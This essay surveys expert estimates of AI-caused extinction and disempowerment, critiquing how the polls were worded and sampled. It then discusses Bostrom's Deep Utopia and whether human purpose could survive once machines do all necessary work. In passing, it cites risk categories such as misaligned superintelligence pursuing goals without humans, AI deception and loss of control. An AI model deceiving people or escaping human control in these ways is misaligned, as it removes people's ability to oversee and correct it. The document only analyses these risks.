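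Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap of about seventy years. One possible reason is that the people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and the job they expected machines to take last, so they may have had a hard case in mind when they reached the general question. Both dates are for when machines could do the work, and employers might take much longer to use them.

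The estimates also depended on how the question was asked. Some respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of existing, and their estimate was 17 years away. It was 34 years away when other respondents instead gave the probability that it would exist within a certain number of years.

The answers to the extinction questions were also inconsistent. A second group of 661 people estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the simpler question. It should have been no higher, because losing control is only one way AI might cause such an outcome. People could also use obedient machines to kill one another. Naming a cause makes a disaster easier to picture, and the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman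 found something similar in the 1980s, when people judged an earthquake causing a deadly flood in California to be more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

A third version limited the question to the next hundred years. AI Impacts' *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* responds to critics who think the project relied on one loaded question. It points out that every respondent estimated the chance of something like extinction in two different ways, and that all four versions had medians of 5 or 10 percent. That is a fair answer to the charge of loaded wording, but the respondents may still be unrepresentative or may not know.

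The means vary more than the medians. The average chance was 16.2 percent on the simplest extinction question but 9 percent for "extremely bad" in the list of five outcomes. Respondents probably gave each outcome a lower chance because the five had to add up to 100 percent. Some may also have thought that permanently losing power would not necessarily be extremely bad for people, in which case the two questions measured different things.

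### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published the results in September 2026 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main figures. On the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment, the median estimate rose from 5 to 10 percent and the mean from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Across all three wordings, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent at 25 percent or more.

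Opinion moved much less than the doubling of the median suggests. People give round numbers, so many answer 5 percent, many answer 10 and few answer in between. When roughly half the respondents say 10 or more, a small shift can move the median from 5 to 10. In 2023 the share who said 10 or more was 47 percent on the simplest wording, 51 percent on the wording about control and 41 percent on the one with a deadline, or about 47 percent overall. A rise from 47 to 51 percent, which is four more people in every hundred, is enough to move the median to 10. The mean, which rose by about two points, is a better guide to the size of the change.

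The expected dates changed too. Researchers now gave an even chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2042, five years earlier than before, and an even chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. They were still divided about the pace of AI development. When asked which speed would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose faster than the current pace, 34 percent chose slower and 29 percent chose the current pace.

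AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about one in ten, before removing people it had invited by mistake. Such a low response rate could badly distort the result. If the people who replied gave an average of 18 percent and the rest would have averaged 8, the average for everyone invited would be 9. There is no particular evidence of a distortion this large, and in 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But they could compare groups only by things like seniority and region, and could not know the opinions of people who never answered.

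The sample probably also contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they predate all AI developments in 2025 and 2026.

A newer poll, by the website Cybernews, is less trustworthy. It questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5 percent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, while 9.7 percent expected it to be extremely negative. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. About 6 percent said that superintelligence already exists, so some respondents must mean something weaker by the word than Bostrom does.

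People can also give extinction a 10 percent chance and rarely think about it. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. Someone who thinks a catastrophe might happen decades from now may still worry more about current problems such as deepfakes.

### Who answers

Other groups have given much higher and much lower estimates than AI researchers. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, mostly leading figures in AI safety. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict things, ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests.

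| Who answered | When | Outcome | By when | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | No deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | No deadline | 10% |
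| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

The estimates at the top and bottom of this table differ partly because they cover different outcomes. The tournament covered only extinction, and people can lose power without dying. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another thought killing everyone would be fairly hard. If many of their colleagues agreed, most of the safety leaders' 25 percent reflects the risk of losing control without extinction.

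But who answered seems to matter at least as much. The 59 safety leaders gave a mean estimate of 34 percent, with individual answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent and nine people saying 70 percent or more. Critics objected that these people had been thinking about existential risk for years because they already believed it was high. One critic also complained that the organisers had invited people from one circle of opinion, recommended memos by its prominent members, and then reported the result as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but accepted that the event selects for people who are concerned. The 59 also include only those who agreed to have their answers published.

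*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who attended a talk at Harvard about AI and extinction and answered almost the same question as the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Before the talk, their mean answer was 50.5 percent. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced since 2023, but the audience was also not a random sample, because people already concerned about the risk may have been more likely to attend.

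The same caution applies to interviews with people inside the laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes a series of interviews filmed by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10 percent, which he calls absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviewees are well informed, but we cannot tell from twelve interviews how common their view is among their colleagues.

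Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may also overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, since optimists are more likely to enter it. Such people might expect progress sooner than outsiders do, and might also expect it to go well. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, as Portfolio reports. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether knowing more about AI makes people more hopeful or hopeful people choose to learn about AI.

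Superforecasters have the best record, but mostly on questions that time answered within a few years. Nobody has a record on human extinction.

### When losing power might not be bad

Several of the safety leaders objected to the question. One did not count it as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still strongly influenced the future, even if humans as they are now no longer existed. Another distinguished a future that preserved few or none of our values from one in which people deliberately handed over to a successor species that shared many of them. The respondent who put the chance of extinction below 10 percent added that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad.

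These answers make the 25 percent harder to interpret. Two respondents could both expect a wise machine to run the world forever, with people comfortable and free in their private lives. One might call that disempowerment and answer 60 percent, while the other might think people had got what they wanted and answer 5 percent. So some of the apparent disagreement about the future is about whether it matters that people are in control, much like the dispute over where to place a benevolent AI dictator.

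### Disagreement since 2021

In an older survey, from 2021, 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers contacted replied. They were asked to assume that an existential catastrophe involving AI had happened and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for "other scenarios".

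Many respondents held strong but opposing views, which looked like indifference when averaged. Each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it a probability of 70 percent or more, while 77 percent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 percent or less. The survey also defined catastrophe very broadly, including futures in which humanity fell far short of its potential because it used AI poorly or too little.

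Later work does not seem to have narrowed the disagreement. None of the later surveys described here repeated the 2021 question exactly, so answers about the scenarios can't be compared directly. The 59 safety leaders surveyed in 2026 were selected partly for sharing a worry, but they still disagreed about whether the overall danger was unlikely or close to certain. The middle half of their answers fell between 14 and 50 percent. In the 2022 tournament, estimates of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent, even after excluding the highest and lowest 5 percent of answers and seven people who said exactly zero.

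*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) cites an experiment in which experts with opposed views on AI risk spent months examining each other's arguments, but their estimates of the risk barely converged.

### The next few years

Short-term forecasts have the advantage that we can check them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the period up to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously rate each risk and explain their ratings, then read one another's reasons and can change their minds over several rounds. This lets people correct misunderstandings without the loudest or most senior person dominating the discussion.

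The experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI. They thought 18 of these had at least a 10 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no further precautions. The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. With practical safeguards in place, the experts still put five risks above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

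"Catastrophe" in this survey meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the numbers are less alarming than they look beside those of the other surveys. Hurricane Katrina alone caused losses of that order, which is about a thousandth of the world's annual output and far from the end of humanity. The definition also included intangible harms as grave as a permanent authoritarian takeover, and Saeri and colleagues concede that the different kinds of harm on their scale may not be equivalent. An expert who says 15 percent might be thinking of a stock market crash or of the collapse of democracy.

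The probabilities of these risks also cannot be combined as if they were independent, because the risks overlap a great deal. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance, the probability of at least one coming about would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. With overlapping risks, one disaster can count under several headings. A race between companies might lead to the release of a dangerous system, which criminals then used in a cyberattack, and that would count under three.

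The study does suggest that many specialists fear other people at least as much as disobedient machines. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found much the same when they interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees' most common concerns were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up out of public view. Of the 59 safety leaders, 43 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to take over. The possibility that a few people will become godlike now worries people who used to concentrate on machines escaping control, though none of these results is an estimate of its probability.

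FRI also runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and its members do not expect superintelligence soon. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert thinks AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Electricity was also such a technology, and it brought enormous change without making humans obsolete.

In the spring of 2026 the panel predicted when AI would be able to do software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters gave the earliest date here, but in 2022 superforecasters had given the lowest chance of extinction. It seems possible, then, to expect fast progress and still think extinction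 very unlikely, though the two groups of superforecasters are not the same people and four eventful years separate their forecasts.

FRI first reported that the panel's experts gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. Critics noticed that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records the correction to the wording.

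The average answer can differ from the chance that respondents give the rapid scenario. If everyone expects the panel to be unanimous in 2030, an average answer of 23 percent means about a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario. But if everyone is sure that progress will be moderate and expects about a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway, the average answer would also be about 23 percent, even though nobody thought rapid progress had any chance.

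### Counting risks and arguments

Researchers can also learn what experts believe from what they write and say. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 kinds of risk from a review of 74 existing frameworks that together contained 1,725 risks. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract arguments about AI from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast (April 2018 to March 2026), and found 1,943 conclusions along with the reasoning behind each.

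They counted 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. The pessimists' main argument, which 12 speakers made a total of 14 times, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans in them. This is the closest their results come to a claim that AI will make humans obsolete, and it concerns humans as a species. The optimists most often replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, which ten speakers argued once each.

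On jobs, by contrast, the podcast's guests argued more often that people would keep useful jobs than that they would lose them, with 66 optimistic conclusions and 36 pessimistic ones. The most common argument, which 17 speakers made, was that machines take over routine tasks and people move up to better work.

These counts can't be read as probabilities. Fridman chooses his guests, and he may invite people with startling views because they make better listening. People also argue about what is controversial and leave out what they take for granted, so the counts may miss widely shared views.

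The frameworks are also limited as evidence of what experts expect. Their writers read one another, so a risk in forty documents may go back to one influential paper. How often a risk appears also depends on how finely the writers divide it, since "fraud" is one entry but "voice-cloning fraud" and "fake invoices" are two. And all 1,725 entries are risks, so the absence of a benefit such as a cure for cancer doesn't show that experts think it unlikely.

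Collecting experts' arguments is still useful because it can show what they disagree about. Koçak and colleagues compared the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers are manageable, with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. LeCun expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that would block manipulative machines much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy answers, in effect, that people can improve a spam filter after it fails, but could not correct a mistake that caused extinction. Both men think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for people to learn from their mistakes.

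Koçak and colleagues traced 40 percent of disagreements about existential risk to different beliefs about cause and effect, 26 percent to different forecasts, and only 11 percent to different values. Forecasts accounted for nearly half of the disagreements about jobs. If these findings are right, evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute.

But values may be less visible in this material than in life, since people on a podcast seldom need to explain that they oppose extinction. They might disagree far more about whether a comfortable life under machine control would be acceptable, as the safety leaders' comments suggest.

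### Godlike power and purpose

None of these surveys asked how likely people are to become godlike. In an interview SMARTmania describes, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, said that a superintelligence itself would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

The nearest substitute for an estimate of the chance that humans become godlike is the 23 percent that AI researchers gave on average to an "extremely good" outcome in 2023. The question's only example of such an outcome was rapid growth in human flourishing, which could happen without humans becoming godlike. Flourishing could grow rapidly if AI cured the main diseases and tripled everyone's income, while people went on working and governing themselves much as before. It could also grow rapidly if a benevolent machine made every important decision, which would leave people well cared for but not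 in charge.

Humans could also become godlike in a future that most respondents would presumably call extremely bad, such as one in which a dozen people commanded an obedient superintelligence and everyone else lived in fear. So an "extremely good" answer means that people would in some sense do very well, but it doesn't indicate whether they would be in control or whether anything would still depend on their effort.

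One poll did offer options that resemble godlike power. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found, asked readers which of his twelve scenarios they would prefer. Their answers don't show which outcomes they think likely, since a reader could prefer "Egalitarian Utopia" but expect "1984". People who choose to answer a poll about superintelligence are also likely to be unusually interested in it.

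Purpose has received a little more attention. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. People struggling to find meaning in their lives because nearly all labour had been automated ranked last. False information ranked first, with 86 percent of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, but more than 30 percent said the same of even the lowest-ranked developments.

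Grace and colleagues point out that respondents might call something concerning because it would be terrible, because it is likely, or both. The low rank therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI researchers expect people to manage perfectly well without work. Timing may also explain it. The thirty years from 2023 end in 2053, but on the question about occupations researchers did not expect an even chance of full automation until 2116. A respondent who thought the loss of work would make people miserable could still have seen little reason for concern before 2053. Automation leaving most people economically powerless ranked ninth, which fits this explanation, since few people would regard poverty and powerlessness as harmless.

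A survey could separate these things by asking respondents to suppose that machines do all the necessary work and everyone has a good income, and then to estimate how many people would feel ten years later that their lives had a purpose. Psychologists and sociologists would be better people to ask than AI researchers, who know a lot about when machines might take over people's work but have no special knowledge of how people would live without it.

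## Purpose if humans held near-unlimited power

Suppose that people stay in charge of superintelligent machines, no tyrant has one to himself, everyone has plenty, and nobody is ill. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in such a world, where no practical goal needs human effort and people can also reshape human nature.

The book wanders on purpose, through fictional lectures, a fox's letters and the life story of a space heater, but one argument drives it:

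1. To have a purpose, a person needs a worthwhile outcome that her own action makes more likely or better.
2. Machines can secure every such outcome, at least as well, without her action.
3. So her action doesn't make any such outcome more likely or better.
4. So she has no purposes left.

Bostrom puts the second premise more cautiously in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), where he claims only that there would be shortcuts to a very wide range of things people might want to achieve. This leaves room for several of his replies, which depend on finding outcomes that have no shortcut.

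A subtraction makes the argument clearer:

reason to act = value of the world with the act − value of the world without it

Suppose a patient's full recovery is worth 100, and the outcome without the small-town doctor, where he would probably do badly, is worth 30. (All such numbers here are invented.) The difference gives her a reason of strength 70 to treat him. If a machine would cure him anyway, the outcome without her treatment is also worth 100, and her reason falls to zero. If she is slower than the machine and he spends an extra week in bed, the outcome with her treatment is worth only 95, and she has a reason of strength 5 to let the machine treat him instead.

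This assumes that the machine will act, not just that it could. If it waits for instructions and nobody has given any, her request saves the patient, so she has a reason of 70 to make it. People who stay in charge therefore keep at least one purpose, deciding what the machines should do. A standing order to cure anyone who falls ill would settle the easy decisions, but the hard ones, on which people disagree, would remain. Bostrom hopes his book will help whoever eventually has to deliberate about what humanity wants from its future.

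### From lost jobs to needless parenting

Bostrom calls losing one's job shallow redundancy. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers this relatively superficial compared with deep redundancy, in which people's private projects become unnecessary too.

If the doctor's clinic closed and she received a generous income, she could run in the woods to stay fit, study Italian and help bring up her granddaughter. Nobody would pay her for this, but her effort would still make a difference, since she wouldn't learn Italian without studying. According to Cuthbertson in *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom's remedy for people in her position is a culture that educates them for leisure and values enjoyment and appreciation above usefulness and efficiency. This would mean rebuilding the school curriculum.

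History suggests that people might be slow to take more leisure. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would become four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work. Bostrom reckons that people now work perhaps 25 percent less and have spent much of the extra wealth on outdoing their neighbours. Some scarcity would remain even in utopia, because two billionaires cannot both own the longest yacht. But people couldn't compete for such things by working, because nobody would want their labour.

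Technology could also take away the doctor's other reasons. Tiny robots could exercise her muscles while she sleeps, so running would no longer make her fitter, and a machine could edit her brain so that she wakes up speaking Italian. She may still run because she likes the woods, but she might discover that she never much liked running itself. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, Bostrom finds that people think they value many activities for their own sake, when a good deal of the value lies in what the activities are for.

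The language lesson is the least certain part of the story. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom says a machine would have to read the state of billions or trillions of synapses, work out what they encode, calculate how to add Italian without disturbing her memories or personality, and make the physical changes. He considers this a job for a mature superintelligence. Until one can do it, anyone who wants to understand something must still study, so deep redundancy might arrive long after the last paid job has gone.

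Child-rearing is the most troubling case. Bostrom writes that parents might be "slightly harming" a child whenever they did some "DIY parenting", because a machine would never be tired or short-tempered. Suppose the machine's care is worth 100 points to the child and the family's care is worth 97. If nothing else counts, the family's care leaves the child 3 points worse off, so they should let the machine take over.

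But continuing the relationship probably does count. Bostrom told Bi that relationships are among the likelier places for purpose to survive. Even if a robot replaced a parent without the child ever noticing, the original relationship would have ended, and people who care about truth in relationships would see that as a loss. If continuing the relationship is worth 10, the family's reason rises from −3 to 7. Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, adds that many of a child's needs are small, so the good of helping one another could outweigh the harm of doing it a little worse. A grandmother might still read the bedtime story, even if she reads it badly, while a machine does the laundry. Lederman also points out that parents who never changed another nappy could still love their children.

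### Pleasure and contemplation

Bostrom offers several replies, each adding something the last left out. The first is pleasure. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress, and that they might change their minds if they could sample what advanced technology would provide. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* treats pleasure as a limit on how bad utopia could get, since people who found nothing else to do could at least live in safe, permanent bliss. The same technology could also make people feel that life is full of meaning.

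A machine that made people blissful by acting on their brains would cure boredom and despair, but it wouldn't give anybody a purpose in the sense used here, because their bliss wouldn't depend on anything they brought about. This may not matter on a subjective theory of meaning, but on an objective theory they would be mistaken to think their lives meaningful, however wonderful they felt.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick tested whether feelings are enough by imagining an experience machine. It could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank and believed it was all happening. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not merely feel as if we had done them.

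People may refuse the machine because they are attached to the life they have, so the test is less decisive than it looks. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. When he told them nothing about their life outside it, roughly half chose to stay. Still, the other half would have had no obvious reason to leave for an unknown life if only experience mattered to them.

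Bostrom's second reply is that people could have richer experiences, enjoying things worth enjoying, such as beauty, truth or goodness. He compares this to the traditional heaven, where the blessed contemplate God. Machines could also sharpen people's appreciation until they understood art that is, in Astral Codex Ten's comparison, as far above Shakespeare as Shakespeare is above a tree frog. Unlike the person in the tank, the doctor who studies a real proof is in touch with something outside her own head. But she is still a spectator, because her attention doesn't make the proof truer or a symphony better.

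Perhaps it is enough for humans to be spectators. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and in *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bayesian Investor considers this a stronger answer than Bostrom's main ones, although Bostrom mentions it only briefly. Lacking a purpose isn't a problem for someone who has sincerely stopped wanting one. For everyone else, this is advice about how to live without a purpose, and following it might take years.

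Nozick also imagined a result machine, which fits Bostrom's problem even better than the tank. It is meant for someone who refuses the tank because she wants to make a real difference to the world, and it produces in the world any result she would have produced. A doctor could have her patients recover and her book written without doing anything herself. Nozick expected people to find this disturbing as well, because the machine would be living their lives for them. If he is right, people want to do things themselves as well as have good outcomes, and the value of a world in which they act must include the value of their acting.

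### Whether games can carry a life

Bostrom's third reply is that some activities may be worth doing for their own sake, as dancing or singing seems to be. If an evening of singing has a value of 5 in itself, the doctor has a reason of that strength to sing, even though a machine could make better music. This restores a reason to be active but doesn't give her anything to aim at, and many activities are dull without an aim, as swinging a golf club would be for most people if there were no ball.

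Bostrom adds that people could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer adopts the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into 18 holes and makes using only a club part of that goal. Carrying the ball round the course and dropping it in by hand would be more efficient, but it wouldn't achieve the goal. People in utopia could set similar limits on anything they did. Someone could resolve to learn Italian by study alone, for example, and brain editing couldn't achieve that.

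The philosopher Bernard Suits discussed this question in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the idle insect from Aesop's fable. Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A player pursues a goal under rules that forbid the most efficient means, and accepts those rules because they make the activity possible. The definition covers much more than sport. Lederman, who prefers the term "artificial projects", includes the race to the South Pole. In Suits's utopia, machines supply every need and computers hold every scientific answer, and the Grasshopper argues that only playing games would be left to do. One of the utopians, William Seeker, still does science, and he avoids looking up the results as a crossword solver avoids the answers page.

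Thomas Hurka's 2006 paper *Games and the Good* argues that playing games can be worthwhile because difficulty itself makes an achievement valuable. A hard task requires someone to fit many steps together and carry them out skilfully, which is good even if the goal is trivial. On this view, climbing Everest would still be a real achievement in utopia. But Hurka also holds that succeeding at something equally hard is worth more when it brings about a great good or prevents a great evil, so a medical researcher's triumph deserves more honour than an athlete's. Games can therefore restore the part of an achievement's value that comes from difficulty, but not the part that comes from a good end.

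Being able to skip an obstacle doesn't make overcoming it worthless. Marathons are worthwhile even though a runner can stop at any time and take a taxi to the finish, because the taxi wouldn't get her what she set out to do. A common objection is that an obstacle isn't real if one can remove it at will, and the doctor climbing Everest could ask to be at the summit, or ask for a body that climbs it in half an hour. Astral Codex Ten replies that people can already hire a helicopter, and that everybody knows this is cheating.

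A stronger version of the objection is that a runner's challenge is real but nothing outside the race depends on it, whereas someone may burn if a firefighter gives up. The runner now also has a job, a family and perhaps a charity she is running for. A life made up entirely of such challenges would be different, and we know little about what it would be like for most people.

One way to raise the stakes would be to create zones where utopia is suspended, which Bostrom suggests in passing. If the doctor fell into a crevasse there, no machine would rescue her. Astral Codex Ten likes the idea but asks what should happen if she changes her mind while dying, and whether the law should permit a zone without a safe word. These zones would bring back danger, but they wouldn't make the doctor needed, because nobody requires her to be on the mountain.

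She could also forget that utopia exists. Astral Codex Ten describes someone who enters a simulation with no memory of her real life and spends a century as Napoleon. She can no longer drop the handicap, because she doesn't know about it, and her struggles feel fully necessary. But she is now in something very like Nozick's tank, and she is wrong to think that France needs her. If the other characters were real people who had also chosen to forget, her decisions would at least affect somebody.

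Advanced technology might also spoil the games themselves. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows exactly what a given body can do, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that perfect genetics and training schedules would let a computer predict every lift. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest might buy victory. These problems are serious for champions and their audiences but less so for ordinary players, since nearly everyone who runs a big-city marathon already has no chance of winning.

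Suits's book makes the best-known case for a life of games, but he doubted that people could stand one, at least if they knew it was a game. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the utopians decide that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than the computers' and that scientists need to solve the old problems again. Eventually they ban the computers, and after enough time everyone believes that carpentry and science are necessary for survival.

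### Being needed by other people

Bostrom's last reply tries to recover purposes that require no pretense. If Anna wants Ben to do something himself, and Ben cares about what she wants, then he has a reason to do it and no machine can do it for him. A child's drawing for its parents is an everyday example. Another, from the Clearer Thinking interview, is a wedding speech. The couple asked the doctor to speak because they want to hear from her. She would let them down if she read out a machine's speech without a thought of her own, even if it were far better than hers.

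This is the most successful of Bostrom's replies, because it shows that the second premise is false as stated. Some outcomes are partly defined by who brings them about. Even if a machine can produce a speech, only the doctor can give the doctor's own speech. Traditions often work the same way. A village that sent robots to perform its rituals would not be keeping them up. A woman whose grandmother asked to be remembered by her descendants has a task that she can't hand to anyone outside the family.

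Bostrom expects that people would also become more sensitive to what he calls quiet values, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but visible only after sunset. Hunger and disease are so urgent that they distract people from these values, and if such problems were solved, people might reasonably care more about subtler things. This could be true, but it is hard to check while those problems remain.

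These ties may not fill much of a life. Most wedding speeches, for example, take an evening to write. Bostrom suggests that people could create more purposes by deliberately adopting wishes for their friends to fulfil. Astral Codex Ten criticizes this as gimmicky and describes an extreme case in which one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber would then have a reason to climb, but the sad person could cure the sadness more easily by dropping the arrangement. A society that relied on this would largely be inventing needs to give people something to do.

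Ordinary relationships are a sturdier source of purpose than tasks invented to keep a friend busy. A father wants his daughter at his birthday dinner because he loves her, not to give her something to do. Many retired people already live for being needed in this way, though it isn't the same as curing people who would otherwise have died.

It also depends on people continuing to want one another. Bostrom thinks that some AI companions may be more charming and attentive than most human friends, and that a generation brought up with them might regard the preference for humans as a hang-up. Robin Hanson makes a broader criticism on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argues that Bostrom asks how people much like himself would want to live, but that future values will differ as much from ours as ours do from those of conquerors who prized honour and numerous descendants. His argument is a good reason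 to distrust detailed forecasts, but it is less useful to someone alive today who might live to see such a world and would bring her present values with her.

### Whether meaning needs work

Many of Bostrom's critics accept his individual replies as far as they go but question whether they are enough together. Bostrom suggests that lives in utopia could be so rich in pleasure and beauty that they would make up for any shortage of meaning. Hammerton's main complaint is that the book doesn't explain how much meaning is worth compared with beauty, which we would need to know to judge that claim. If one person would gladly give up being useful for a thousand years of bliss and another would refuse, Bostrom's replies give us no way to tell which of them is mistaken.

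Hammerton makes a similar point about Bostrom's account of meaning. Bostrom reads Metz's theory as saying that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in deep utopia could not do. He answers that they could still love and appreciate the good, probably better than we can, and asks why that shouldn't be enough. He then offers his own theory, on which meaning comes from an "encompassing transcendental purpose", roughly one that takes up much of a person's life and points beyond her everyday concerns. This theory does not require her to produce anything of value. Hammerton finds it plausible but objects that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. The objection seems fair, because anyone can save meaning in utopia by choosing a theory that doesn't require usefulness, so the choice needs an independent argument.

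The Serbian philosopher Miloš Agatonović (2025) rejects Bostrom's thought experiment, claiming that it overlooks how closely meaning and values are tied to work, which has traditionally been a way for people to realise themselves. In a second paper, *Robot Autonomy and Post-Labor Utopia* (2025), he makes the same point about work and meaning, and warns that people surrounded by autonomous machines could become enslaved by their own ideas.

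The strength of this claim depends on what counts as work. If work means a paid job, the claim is too strong, because it implies that the lives of children, pensioners and full-time parents are empty. If it means any sustained effort to make or master something, then the doctor is working when she studies Italian, and Bostrom's utopia still includes work, though he calls it something else. The claim is most interesting if work means effort that other people really need, but then it is hard to say that Bostrom overlooks it, since his book is about the problem of losing such work.

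Lederman is drawn to that third version. He thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that a world without needed work would have lost something. The young Karl Marx went further and held that people fully realise their nature only by producing what others need. But Lederman answers that it would be a strange kind of narcissism to regret the end of disease because it took away one's chance to be a hero. A good doctor wants her patients to be well more than she wants to be the one who heals them.

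He is less convincing on discovery, where he argues that being first doesn't matter. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse. That seems right, but the alien's penicillin never reached Fleming's patients, whereas a superintelligence's would. The example shows that Fleming didn't need to be first, but not whether he needed to make a difference.

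Lederman concludes that people could reasonably grieve the loss of needed work while still preferring the world without it. He draws a comparison with his in-laws' valley in the Italian Alps, where the dying dialects have words for every stage in the life of a chestnut. The old people there miss what has gone, but they don't want to return to the days when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

### Living for a million years

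Utopians who never grew old would have a further difficulty, because a purpose that fills an ordinary life would fill only a small part of theirs. Thirty years of raising children would take up 3 percent of a thousand-year life.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become unbearable however well it went. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character from a play by Karel Čapek. (Čapek also wrote the play that gave us the word "robot".) An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for 300 years, and she has become cold and indifferent to everything. In the end she refuses to take it again, and dies. Williams's argument runs roughly as follows:

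1. What gives a person reason to go on living is a set of desires that don't merely assume she will be alive, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up.
2. If her character stays the same, she will eventually have done everything that could matter to someone of that character, and will be bored.
3. If her character changes enough to prevent this, the later person's aims will have so little to do with hers that she has no reason now to want that person's life.
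4. So living for ever is not something that she has reason to want.

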